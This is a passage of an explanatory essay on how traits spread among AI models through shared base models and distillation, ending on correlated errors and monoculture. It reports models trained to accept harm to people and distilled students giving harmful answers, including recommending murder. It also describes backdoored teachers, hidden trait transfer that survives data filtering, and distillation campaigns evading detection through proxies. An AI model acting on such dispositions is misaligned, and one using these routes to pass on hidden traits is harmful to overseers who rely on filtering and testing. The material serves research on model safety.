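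Other measures give mixed results. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Qwen made up half of the open-weight choices in research papers that used only one model family. On OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, DeepSeek and the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi led open-weight traffic in January 2026, with 31 and 27 percent. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that the concentration of downloads on Hugging Face fell sharply from early 2024, though it covered many kinds of models besides language models. Counting derivatives is the best way to measure which models inherit from which, but it gives a hobbyist's experiment the same weight as a product with a million users.

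Companies sell products built on other developers' models. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity announced a new version of Sonar, the model that answers its users' searches, made by further training Meta's Llama 3.3. That month it also released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1. The original avoided topics that the Chinese government considers sensitive, so experts identified about 300 of them and Perplexity retrained the model to answer questions about them. Other companies that built on R1 inherited the evasions unless they also trained them away. Customers notice a refusal to discuss a topic much more easily than a circular preference.

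### Siblings that change in the same way

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. Developers who upload a model can add a tag that identifies the model they started from, and Laufer and colleagues used these tags to reconstruct family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants over several generations. Eighteen came directly from the base model, and only two of those had descendants of their own.

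Laufer and colleagues measured how similar two models were by comparing the short records Hugging Face stores for them, which include details such as license, task and supported languages. They counted the words and word pairs in each record, gave more weight to rare ones, and calculated how closely the weighted counts matched. They included only fine-tuned models and their parents, so that each model had at most one parent.

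Models from the same family were more alike than models picked at random. But siblings, models fine-tuned from the same parent, resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Random changes would have left them closer to the parent. If each sibling changed a random tenth of its traits, it would still match the parent on 90 percent of them, but two siblings would match each other on only about 81 percent. Siblings can be closer to each other only if they tend to change in the same direction. For instance, a base model might list 20 languages, while most of the developers who fine-tune it list only English.

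Parent and child models had different licenses in 15 percent of cases and different tasks in 23 percent. Licenses tended to become more permissive, sometimes apparently in breach of the parent's terms. When Laufer and colleagues arranged the most common licenses in the order that best fit the changes, 84 percent of all license changes ran in the same direction. Many models also come with longer descriptions, and those of children were about half as long as those of their parents.

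In the Price equation, changes like these are part of the transmission term, not the selection term. Coherence could change in the same way. If most developers fine-tuned their models on similar conversations, a whole family of models might become less coherent at once, and customers comparing models within that family would find little difference between them.

However, the study measured how developers describe their models, and a license can change without any change to the weights. Siblings may also resemble each other partly because of the tools developers use, since about 30 percent of derived models have descriptions that mention automatic generation. Siblings' records also share a tag for their parent that the parent's own record lacks, which would make siblings look more alike if the comparison included those tags. The study is therefore stronger evidence about descent and developers'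 habits than about how models behave.

The tags are also incomplete, but researchers can check some relationships by examining the weights. In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) subtract a suspected child's weights from the parent's and build a third model from the difference. They test whether the knowledge in that model accounts for what the child has lost or altered. This works because a fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights and keeps traces of them.

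### How the ability to use images spread

In *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, Cebrian (2026) used the same collection of models to track the ability to work with images as well as text. In biology, a founder effect occurs when a population descends from a few individuals and so inherits whatever traits they happened to have.

Fine-tuning hardly ever gave text-generating models the ability to handle both images and text. Only 50 of the 22,928 models fine-tuned from text-generating parents (0.2 percent) had it. The ability passed much more easily from parents that already had it, which accounted for 1,005 of the 1,063 fine-tuned models with the ability (94.5 percent). The most popular parent, a document-reading model from the South Korean company Naver, accounted for 28 percent of the fine-tuning links between image-and-text models, and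 the top three accounted for 49 percent. This concentration was greatest early on and eased as other founding models gained descendants.

About 60 percent of image-and-text models had no recorded parent, and Cebrian treats them as founders of new lineages. Some probably belong to existing lineages, because developers don't always record a parent and many image-and-text models contain an older text model.

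Coherence may be easier to add to a text model than vision. Vision requires new components and a supply of images, but a developer might make a model's preferences more consistent just by training it on better examples. In that case, coherence could arise independently in many lineages. If coherence over long tasks instead requires expensive training of the base model, it may spread as vision did, and how common it becomes will depend on which few founders have it.

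### Whether fine-tuned models supply enough variation

There are many fine-tuned models, but variance depends on how much they differ, not on how many there are. In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) counted 2,556,240 models on Hugging Face in February 2026, about 750,000 of which had a recorded parent.

Many derived models are near copies of their parents. About a fifth of the derived models Wei and colleagues classified are quantized versions, which store the parent's weights less precisely to save memory. Another two fifths are adapters, which add small trainable parts and leave the parent's weights unchanged. Adapters can change behavior considerably, but a developer who trains one to write legal summaries has no particular reason to change how consistent the model's preferences are.

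The total variance in coherence is the variance between families plus the average variance within them. Suppose three families contain 70, 15 and 15 percent of all models and have average coherence scores of 3, 2 and 4. The variance between families is 0.3. If fine-tuning adds a variance of 0.1 within each family, the total is 0.4, which would fall to 0.1 if everyone moved to the largest family. Selection for coherence would then be a quarter as fast. If fine-tuning instead added a variance of 2 within each family, the choice of family would hardly matter and the objection would succeed. Family trees can't show which case is closer to reality, because they contain no measurements of coherence.

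Variation within a family also has to last. In the network that Wei and colleagues built, fewer than 5 percent of derived models had recorded descendants of their own. For those that did, they compared how many new models descended from the model in the 90 days after its release with how many descended only from its parent. The resulting index ranges from −1, if all new models came from the parent alone, to 1, if they all came from the newer model. The average was −0.53. The index tends to be lower for models derived from famous ones, since a popular parent keeps attracting developers whatever its derived models are like. Even so, an unusually coherent fine-tuned model is unlikely to start a lineage.

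A fine-tuned model's improvement could still spread in ways that Hugging Face's records don't show. Alibaba might adopt another developer's successful fine-tuning method for the next Qwen, for example, but Hugging Face doesn't record a link even between Qwen2 and Qwen3. Developers also combine models from different lineages. NVIDIA's Eagle2.5-8B joins a Qwen language model to an image model from Google.

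Competition between model families has been fierce, with Mistral, Llama and Qwen each leading in turn within little more than two years. Lambert and Brand attribute Llama 3's success partly to its permissive license and range of sizes, and they find that small models account for most of Qwen's lead in downloads. If developers choose base models for reasons like these, each new leading family spreads its own level of coherence, whether high or low, to the systems built on it.

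None of these studies covers the closed models of the leading developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models secret and publish little about their architectures. Products that use those models through a paid API do not appear in model family trees, although they may have far more users than most models on Hugging Face. Closed developers may add variation, since they train their own base models and may use unpublished designs. But there are only a few such developers, no matter how many products run on their models.

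## What distillation passes from one model to another

Rival developers can train their own models on a closed model's answers, even though they can't fine-tune the model itself as they can Qwen or Llama. This kind of distillation can pass traits between models that share no weights. If it passes on much more than the ability a developer wants, AI systems built on separate base models may be more alike than their separate origins suggest.

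### How a student learns from a teacher

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the standard form of distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. It uses a softened version of the teacher's probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

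Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature. At a temperature of 1 the formula gives the model's ordinary probabilities, and higher temperatures make them more equal. Suppose a teacher completes "The animal in the snow was a" with logits of 5 for "dog", 3 for "wolf" and 0 for "car". Its ordinary probabilities are 87.6, 11.8 and 0.6 percent. At a temperature of 4 they become 53, 32 and 15 percent. A student trained on these probabilities can learn that a wolf is a much more sensible answer than a car, which it couldn't learn from the word "dog" alone.

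The student computes its own softened probabilities, qᵢ, and training adjusts its weights to reduce this loss:

L = α · T² · Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) − (1 − α) · ln q(c)

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the student's predictions match the teacher's exactly and grows as they differ more. The last term rewards accuracy, since q(c) is the student's ordinary probability for the correct token. The developer picks α, between 0 and 1, to balance matching the teacher against accuracy. Raising the temperature shrinks the adjustments from the first term by a factor of about T², so the formula multiplies that term by T² to compensate.

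A rival can seldom use this method, because companies that sell access to closed models usually return text and at most a few of the probabilities. It can still train a student to predict the teacher's text, with a loss of −ln q(y) for each token y that the teacher wrote. This works because the loss, averaged over the teacher's possible answers, equals the same divergence (at a temperature of 1) plus a constant, as Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) write out in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. With unlimited text, the student would therefore learn the teacher's probabilities. With limited text, it learns rare behavior badly. The teacher in the example would write "car" only about once in 170 attempts.

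*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested teachers with a backdoor that made them refuse almost every request containing a secret trigger. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behavior, though they did inherit broader traits. Students trained on the teachers' output probabilities could inherit much more of the backdoor.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each token, so the student gets corrections for the mistakes it actually makes.

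### Distillation between rival companies

Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude:

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
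|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, harmless substitutes for politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If Anthropic's account is right, a developer can start copying a new market leader within a day.

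In the same month, OpenAI wrote to US lawmakers that it saw signs DeepSeek was still trying to distill leading models. Google reported that one campaign had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts. In September, an advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), also accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. It describes distillation as the core of the companies' strategy and lists variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the teacher models. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) puts a single Alibaba operation at 151 million exchanges. At the end of the month, OpenAI accused Moonshot too, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

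After US officials turned their attention to Moonshot's Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models but also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated the ministry's response as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. In February, the investor news feed iTiger reported in *Anthropic Accuses Three Chinese AI Firms of "Illegal Distillation"* that Moonshot and MiniMax had issued no formal response.

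Nobody outside these companies knows how much the exchanges changed their models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure the role of distillation in China's AI sector. A developer may discard most of what it collects. Even if Moonshot kept all 3.4 million exchanges and each contained 5,000 tokens, the total would be 17 billion tokens, about 0.1 percent of the text it used for Kimi K2's initial training. The exchanges could still be important, because the later stages of training use much less text and have a large influence on behavior. To measure the effect, someone would have to train the same model without the exchanges. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter, and it cites the campaigns as a reason for restricting chip exports to China.

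The allegations also suggest that distillers choose what they copy. By Anthropic's account, DeepSeek asked Claude to write evasive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own model to avoid such subjects. If so, DeepSeek's model would have learned from Claude a behavior that Claude doesn't normally show.

Anthropic has responded with software that looks for repetitive traffic and for attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning. It also shares evidence with other companies, checks some kinds of accounts more strictly, and is trying to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. Proxy services make detection difficult by mixing distillation with ordinary requests, and one ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A distiller can also buy other people's conversations with a model. *US frontier AI companies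 warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this as much harder to stop. If countermeasures worked, they would preserve some variation among AI systems but also slow the spread of any improvement in coherence.

### From borrowed style to borrowed ability

Early attempts at copying closed models transferred less than they seemed to. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly answers from ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the best student's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But tests of factual knowledge, coding and reasoning showed little or no improvement on tasks that the training data barely covered. The students had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style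 but not what it knew. They improved when built on a larger base model, but hardly at all when given more imitation data. They also became less likely to produce toxic text, so they had learned some of ChatGPT's restraint as well as its style.

Later distillation transferred ability as well. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them step-by-step reasoning written by its R1 model. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition after this training. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, solved 47 percent. The distilled models were built on much stronger base models than Gudibande's, and they were trained on the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers.

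Distillation is therefore a good way to catch up with a rival, which gives developers a strong reason to use it. But a trait can hitchhike on an ability only if both pass from teacher to student, and developers could hope to prevent this by removing questionable text from the training data.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

Filtering the text a teacher model produces doesn't always stop its traits from passing to the student. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They collected 30,000 continuations, threw out any that weren't properly formatted numbers, and kept 10,000. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on these and asked for its favorite animal using 50 wordings of the question. It named the owl more than 60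 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent before. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no comparable effect. The same thing happened with other animals, with trees, and with computer code in place of numbers. Cloud and colleagues call this effect subliminal learning.

In a more worrying experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which also makes the model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They had this teacher continue lists of numbers, then removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the rest gave harmful answers to about 10 percent of neutral questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original GPT-4.1 gave none, and students of harmless teachers gave them less than 1 percent of the time.

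In another version, the teacher wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers discarded wrong answers and anything another model rated even slightly suspect, which removed 56 percent of the teacher's solutions. The student still gave harmful answers, including some that recommended murder, about 8 percent of the time.

These traits hardly passed between different models. Among four OpenAI models, only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed preferences to each other through numbers, and the two reportedly started from the same initial weights. If the numbers had contained a coded reference to owls, other models should have been able to pick it up too. A model also didn't start to prefer owls when it read the numbers in its prompt without training on them.

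Cloud and colleagues also prove that the effect should arise in any neural network under certain conditions. The reasoning is short if the student minimizes the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher then changes its weights by a small amount Δ in learning to love owls. Let J be the matrix that describes how a small change in the weights alters the outputs on the training data. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. One step of training moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ, and

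Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change and, except in rare cases, moves at least slightly towards it. This holds whatever the training data are about. If the two models start from different weights, their outputs differ for many other reasons and the proof no longer applies. The proof also covers only a single small step and doesn't establish how strong the effect will be.

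A further experiment with small networks that recognize handwritten digits showed that the two networks don't need identical starting weights, as long as they behave alike at the start. Cloud and colleagues suggest that a developer could create this similarity by first training one model to imitate the other. Repeated distillation from the same rival might therefore make a student more receptive to that rival's other traits.

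### Why the effect is strong in some experiments and absent in others

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how training on numbers can pass a love of cats from one model to another. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Telling a model to love cats changes its activations in much the same way whatever it is working on, so adding a fixed list of numbers to them, called a steering vector, can imitate the instruction. The vector makes the model talk about cats and also slightly changes which digits it writes. A student model that learns to write the same digits acquires a similar vector, and with it the preference for cats.

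Several tests support this account. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher, the numbers lost nearly all their effect. When they undid the corresponding change in the student, more than half of its new preference disappeared. The account also predicts which traits will pass. Adding a steering vector for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs didn't make the model prefer those animals, and students didn't learn these preferences from numbers either. Finally, the account explains that transfer between models is weak because a vector for a love of cats affects one model's digits in a particular way, and another model represents cats differently.

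How the student is trained also matters. Most of these experiments trained only small adapters, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was strongest with medium-sized adapters and vanished when all the weights were trainable. The effect also depended on the instruction at the start of the conversation. In one setting, a student named wolves in 50 percent of its answers when given the standard instruction used in training and 13 percent without it, compared with 9 percent originally. A developer who changed that instruction might therefore remove the trait by accident, or at least hide it.

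Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment in September and confirmed the main result for Qwen2.5-7B. Preferences for politicians passed even more strongly. A student trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred Donald Trump named him in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for a student of a neutral teacher. Preferences passed less strongly through chess moves than through numbers. Students named some animals less often after training on numbers from teachers that preferred those animals, and Mistral's Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait.

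A student may also acquire a trait close to the teacher's instead of the same one. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers preferences for colors, cities or animals, 30 of each, and measured how much more likely each possible answer became in the student. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's preferred one, and in most of those cases it came from the same group, such as greens or big cats. Because this copying is inexact, it can create a little variation as well as remove it.

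In October 2026, Tang, Anand and Paulo, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, challenged the idea that teacher and student must share a base model. They compared small models that differed in their initial weights, in the order of their training data, or in both, and they trained some of these models themselves. They counted how many students of a biased teacher ended up with a stronger preference than every control student, and how large the gain was in those cases. For Pythia models with 160 million weights, which learned from numbers, the results were:

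| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among these, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Some transfer occurred in every condition, including between models of different sizes and architectures, so none of these shared features is necessary. But the typical gain fell from 35 points to less than 1, and the gains in the last three rows would be smaller if they included the students that didn't beat the controls. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a similar gap in larger models. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, a Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, compared with a few percent for a Llama student.

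These findings are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. Cloud and colleagues proved that shared initial weights are enough for some transfer, which leaves open whether it can happen without them. Their tests between different models were much smaller than the later ones and could easily have missed a gain of one or two points. The disagreement about LoRA is harder to settle. Tang and colleagues observed transfer when all the weights were trainable, but their model was about a fiftieth the size of the one in which Nief and colleagues saw it disappear.

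The method of distillation also matters. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pairs that shared a model. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Much of this transfer was easier to explain than transfer through numbers, because the teacher gave the word "bear" a higher probability and the student could learn that directly. When the researchers left animal names out of the comparison, the effect dropped sharply.

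A student model may not show a trait even when its training data contain it. Hu and colleagues searched for the instruction that would make the original model most likely to produce a given set of numbers. In the standard experiment, 18 of the 20 instructions they recovered named the right animal. They could also identify the trait in some data that had not influenced a student, and training the student differently then produced the trait. Ministral's apparent immunity might therefore disappear under other training settings.

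### A disposition that comes with correct answers

A developer that wants to catch up with a rival usually collects good answers to useful questions from the rival's model, rather than lists of numbers. It checks the answers and trains a different base model on them. Tang and Yen (2026) tested almost exactly this process in *Imprinting*.

Tang and Yen trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios. One version learned to accept a risk of harm to people in order to reach a goal, and the other learned to avoid it. In a separate test on business decisions, the risk-accepting version avoided harmful options 25 percent of the time and the risk-avoiding version 56 percent, though their scores on knowledge and reasoning were practically the same. Both then answered thousands of science and mathematics questions, and Tang and Yen kept only correct answers to questions that all their versions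 could solve. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral 8B and IBM's Granite 4.1 8B on these answers. None of the three shares a base model with the teacher.

All three students got better at questions they hadn't seen, and all three shifted towards their teacher's attitude to harm. The Qwen student avoided harmful options 31 percent of the time after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and 59 percent after learning from the other. Granite did so 28 and 52 percent of the time. The teachers were 31 points apart, so the students reproduced roughly three quarters or more of the difference. The choice of teacher also mattered more than the choice of base model. Changing the teacher changed each student's score by more than 23 points, while the Qwen and Granite students of the same teacher differed by at most about 7.

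Even Ministral shifted a little, although it had barely responded to numbers in van der Weijden and colleagues' experiments, so written answers can apparently pass on traits that numbers can't.

Tang and Yen then tried to separate the ability from the attitude. At about 2 percent of the positions in the answers, the two teachers would have chosen different tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Ignoring these positions during training reduced the gap between the students from 28 to 20 points for Qwen and from 23 to 10 for Granite, without a significant loss of accuracy. Having another model rewrite all the answers didn't eliminate the gap. Later training that rewarded safer responses made the students of the harm-accepting teacher more cautious, but they remained 13 points (Qwen) and 7 points (Granite) below students of the unmodified teacher that had received the same training.

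The attitude also passed to the students, though less strongly, when they wrote their own answers and the teacher only scored each token. DeepSeek's alleged use of Claude as a grader might therefore have passed on attitudes too, but a grade for a whole answer contains much less information than a score for every token.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, found the same pattern with opinions. They trained Llama models on survey answers so that each leaned towards one of two groups, such as Democrats or Republicans. These models then answered 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary tests of language, knowledge and mathematics. Students from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families trained on these answers leaned the same way as their teacher in every combination tested, including on survey questions the teacher had never trained on.

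This is close to what the theory of hitchhiking requires. The student gains the ability the developer wants, along with an unrelated disposition. Checking the answers for errors doesn't remove the disposition, and someone who tests only the ability won't notice it. The trait can also affect systems that use the student. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), an image generator that used a student to process prompts drew the teacher's favorite animal more often.

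But students inherit only some of their teachers' traits. With a Mistral teacher in place of Qwen3-32B, the attitude to harm passed more weakly, and the Granite students barely differed. Students also didn't consistently inherit how readily their teachers refused harmful requests. This may be because correct answers to science questions rarely include refusals, and students learn rare behavior badly from text. Anthropic likewise expects distilled models to lose most of a teacher's safeguards. Researchers in both studies also gave their teachers strong leanings on purpose, so the quirks that commercial models acquire by accident may pass on more weakly.

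In the simplest hitchhiking model, imitators copy all of a system's traits or none. With distillation, a developer can mix answers from several teachers with its own data, test the result and train it further. A bad trait can spread this way, but less easily than if the developer had downloaded the weights.

### Whether circular preferences would pass

No published study appears to have tested whether a student inherits inconsistent preferences from its teacher. The experiments on animals, harm and political opinions concern what a model prefers, and a model can prefer owls, accept risks or side with Republicans without being inconsistent.

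The steering-vector account gives some reason to doubt that a circular preference would pass easily through unrelated data. A love of owls is a constant push in one direction. If a vector simply made each option more or less attractive by a fixed amount, the options would have a fixed order and no circle could arise. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A must respond to the particular pair it is offered, which makes its preference more like a backdoor than a love of owls, and backdoors passed poorly through text. But circular choices may result from a broader habit, such as favoring whichever option comes first or choosing according to how a question is worded, and such a habit could pass as readily as an attitude to harm.

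The problem would be simpler for a developer who distilled a teacher's choices directly, for example by asking it to compare thousands of pairs of answers. If the teacher's choices were circular, the training data would be too, and a student that learned the data well would make the same circular choices.

Distillation could also create circular preferences that no teacher had. Suppose a developer combines equal numbers of choices from three coherent teachers. The first ranks the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so a student that matches the combined data will make each of these choices two thirds of the time. If it always gives its most likely answer, its preferences are circular. The three US agencies allege that Chinese developers try to distill the best features of each leading American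 model, so a student may well have several teachers. Competition among the teachers could have made each of them coherent without making the student coherent.

An experiment like Tang and Yen's could test for inheritance. Researchers would train one teacher to have a specific circular preference and another to have a consistent one, let both solve the same mathematics problems, and distill the correct solutions into students with various base models. They would need to look for the teacher's particular circle, because the three pairwise choices among three options can turn out in eight ways, two of which are circular, and a student that answers at random will therefore look incoherent a quarter of the time. If the specific circle appeared only in students that shared the teacher's base model, models from separate lineages would keep some protection against each other's faults. If it also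 appeared in the others, developers could pass on incoherence to rivals who had trained their own base models.

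## How alike AI systems behave, and whether they share incoherence

Shared base models and distillation could make AI systems very similar, but records of which model was built from which don't show how the systems behave. Researchers have therefore asked different companies' models the same questions and compared the answers. Most of these studies compare errors or writing, and only a few compare preferences, which matter most for the argument about coherence.

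### Monoculture

In farming, a monoculture is an area planted with a single variety of a crop, so one disease can ruin the whole harvest. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) define an algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They prove that such a monoculture can make decisions worse even if no disaster occurs, and that it can arise even when every decision-maker acts sensibly.

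In their model, two companies each hire one person from the same pool. A company can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm from an outside vendor. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both companies the same ranking, whereas human evaluators make their mistakes independently. The companies choose in random order, and each hires the top remaining candidate on its list.

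The proof assumes two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must on average be better than the second candidate on that list. Second, the company that hires second must do better when the company before it used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, however accurate the human evaluators are, there is an algorithm more accurate than they are that each company will want to use whatever its rival does. Yet both companies would hire better people if neither used it.

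For example, let three candidates be worth 2, 1 and 0. A human evaluator ranks the best one first 57 percent of the time and the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time. (Both follow the Mallows model, a standard formula in which a ranking becomes less likely with every pair it puts in the wrong order.) The average value of a company's hire is then:

| The company uses | Rival uses a human evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
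|---|---|---|
| A human evaluator | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| The algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both companies adopt it and end up with 1.236 instead of 1.241. They do worse because the company that hires second doesn't get an independent ranking. If the algorithm ranks the best candidate last, neither company hires that person, whereas a second evaluator might have noticed the mistake.

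The loss in this example is less than half a percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. But the example shows how a monoculture can form without anyone wanting it. If each customer does best with the leading AI model, demand alone can drive out the others, even if all customers would be better off with more variety.

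Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extended the term to systems that are merely similar because they share components, such as training data or a base model. Their component-sharing hypothesis predicts that such systems will tend to fail the same people. They test this by dividing the rate at which all the systems fail the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. For example, if two companies' systems each wrongly reject 10 percent of applicants and their errors are independent, 1 percent of applicants would be wrongly rejected by both. If 4 percent are wrongly rejected by both, the measure is 4.

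Sharing training data reliably raised this measure on three fairness datasets. Sharing a base model had mixed effects, which surprised Bommasani and colleagues. Systems were more alike when the researchers froze the base model and trained only a small final layer on top than when they fine-tuned the base model itself. The models were tiny by today's standards, but the result suggests that products that lightly adapt the same base model will differ least.

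More developers don't necessarily bring more variety. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish two reasons why several models might all fail on the same case. One is chance during training, such as the random starting weights. If each of five models has an independent 30 percent chance of mishandling a case, all five will mishandle it only 0.2 percent of the time. The other is a gap in the data they share. If the data contain no examples of some kind of case, all five models may fail on it, and training more models on the same data won't help much. A larger dataset is less likely to have such a gap. If a kind of case makes up one in 1,000 examples, a dataset of 1,000 examples has a 37 percent chance of containing none, while a dataset of 5,000 has a chance of less than 1 percent.

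A similar gap could exist for coherence. If the text all developers train on lacks the examples that would correct a circular preference, ten developers may be hardly more likely than one to build a system without that preference.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer. They used the published answers from two leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and one, called Helm, run by Stanford University:

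| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer if models guessed at random | 13% | 33% |
| Increase if the models come from the same company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if they have the same architecture | 7.6 points | Not measured |

More accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes. On Helm, when two models of average accuracy from different companies were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60 percent of the time. The figure rose to about 74 percent if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average, a much larger increase than the one from sharing a company. Some pairs gave almost identical wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong,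 although neither company has announced any connection between the models.

Random guessing is a very low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose each question has three wrong answers, and any model that errs has a 75 percent chance of picking the most tempting one. Two models that err independently will then pick the same wrong answer 59 percent of the time, which is almost exactly the average on Helm.

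Errors in the answer key may partly explain the effect of accuracy. Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6.5 percent of the questions in MMLU, the test that Helm used, contain an error. If a model scores 85 percent and the key is wrong on 3 percent of the questions, up to a fifth of the model's apparent mistakes could be correct answers. Other good models would give the same correct answers, and Kim and colleagues would count this as agreement on a mistake.

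Kim and colleagues also simulated how agreement between models affects job applicants, using 20 models to rate résumés. Each company interviewed the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 companies had chosen at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interview. When each company used a randomly picked model, about 20 percent received none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so shared mistakes may not explain the whole difference.

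Models also make similar errors in forecasting, though this evidence has a similar weakness. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events on the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with earlier figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the models amount to a single forecaster with some noise.

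But this measure produces high correlations even between forecasters who have nothing in common. Suppose two people who know nothing about the events and never talk to each other write down numbers scattered around 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If half the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.86, because both forecasts are usually too high when an event doesn't happen and too low when it does. To establish that the models are unusually alike, Spiro would need to compare them with individual human forecasters on the same events. All three models also overestimated how often things would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a clearer sign of a shared fault.

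### Similar answers to open-ended questions

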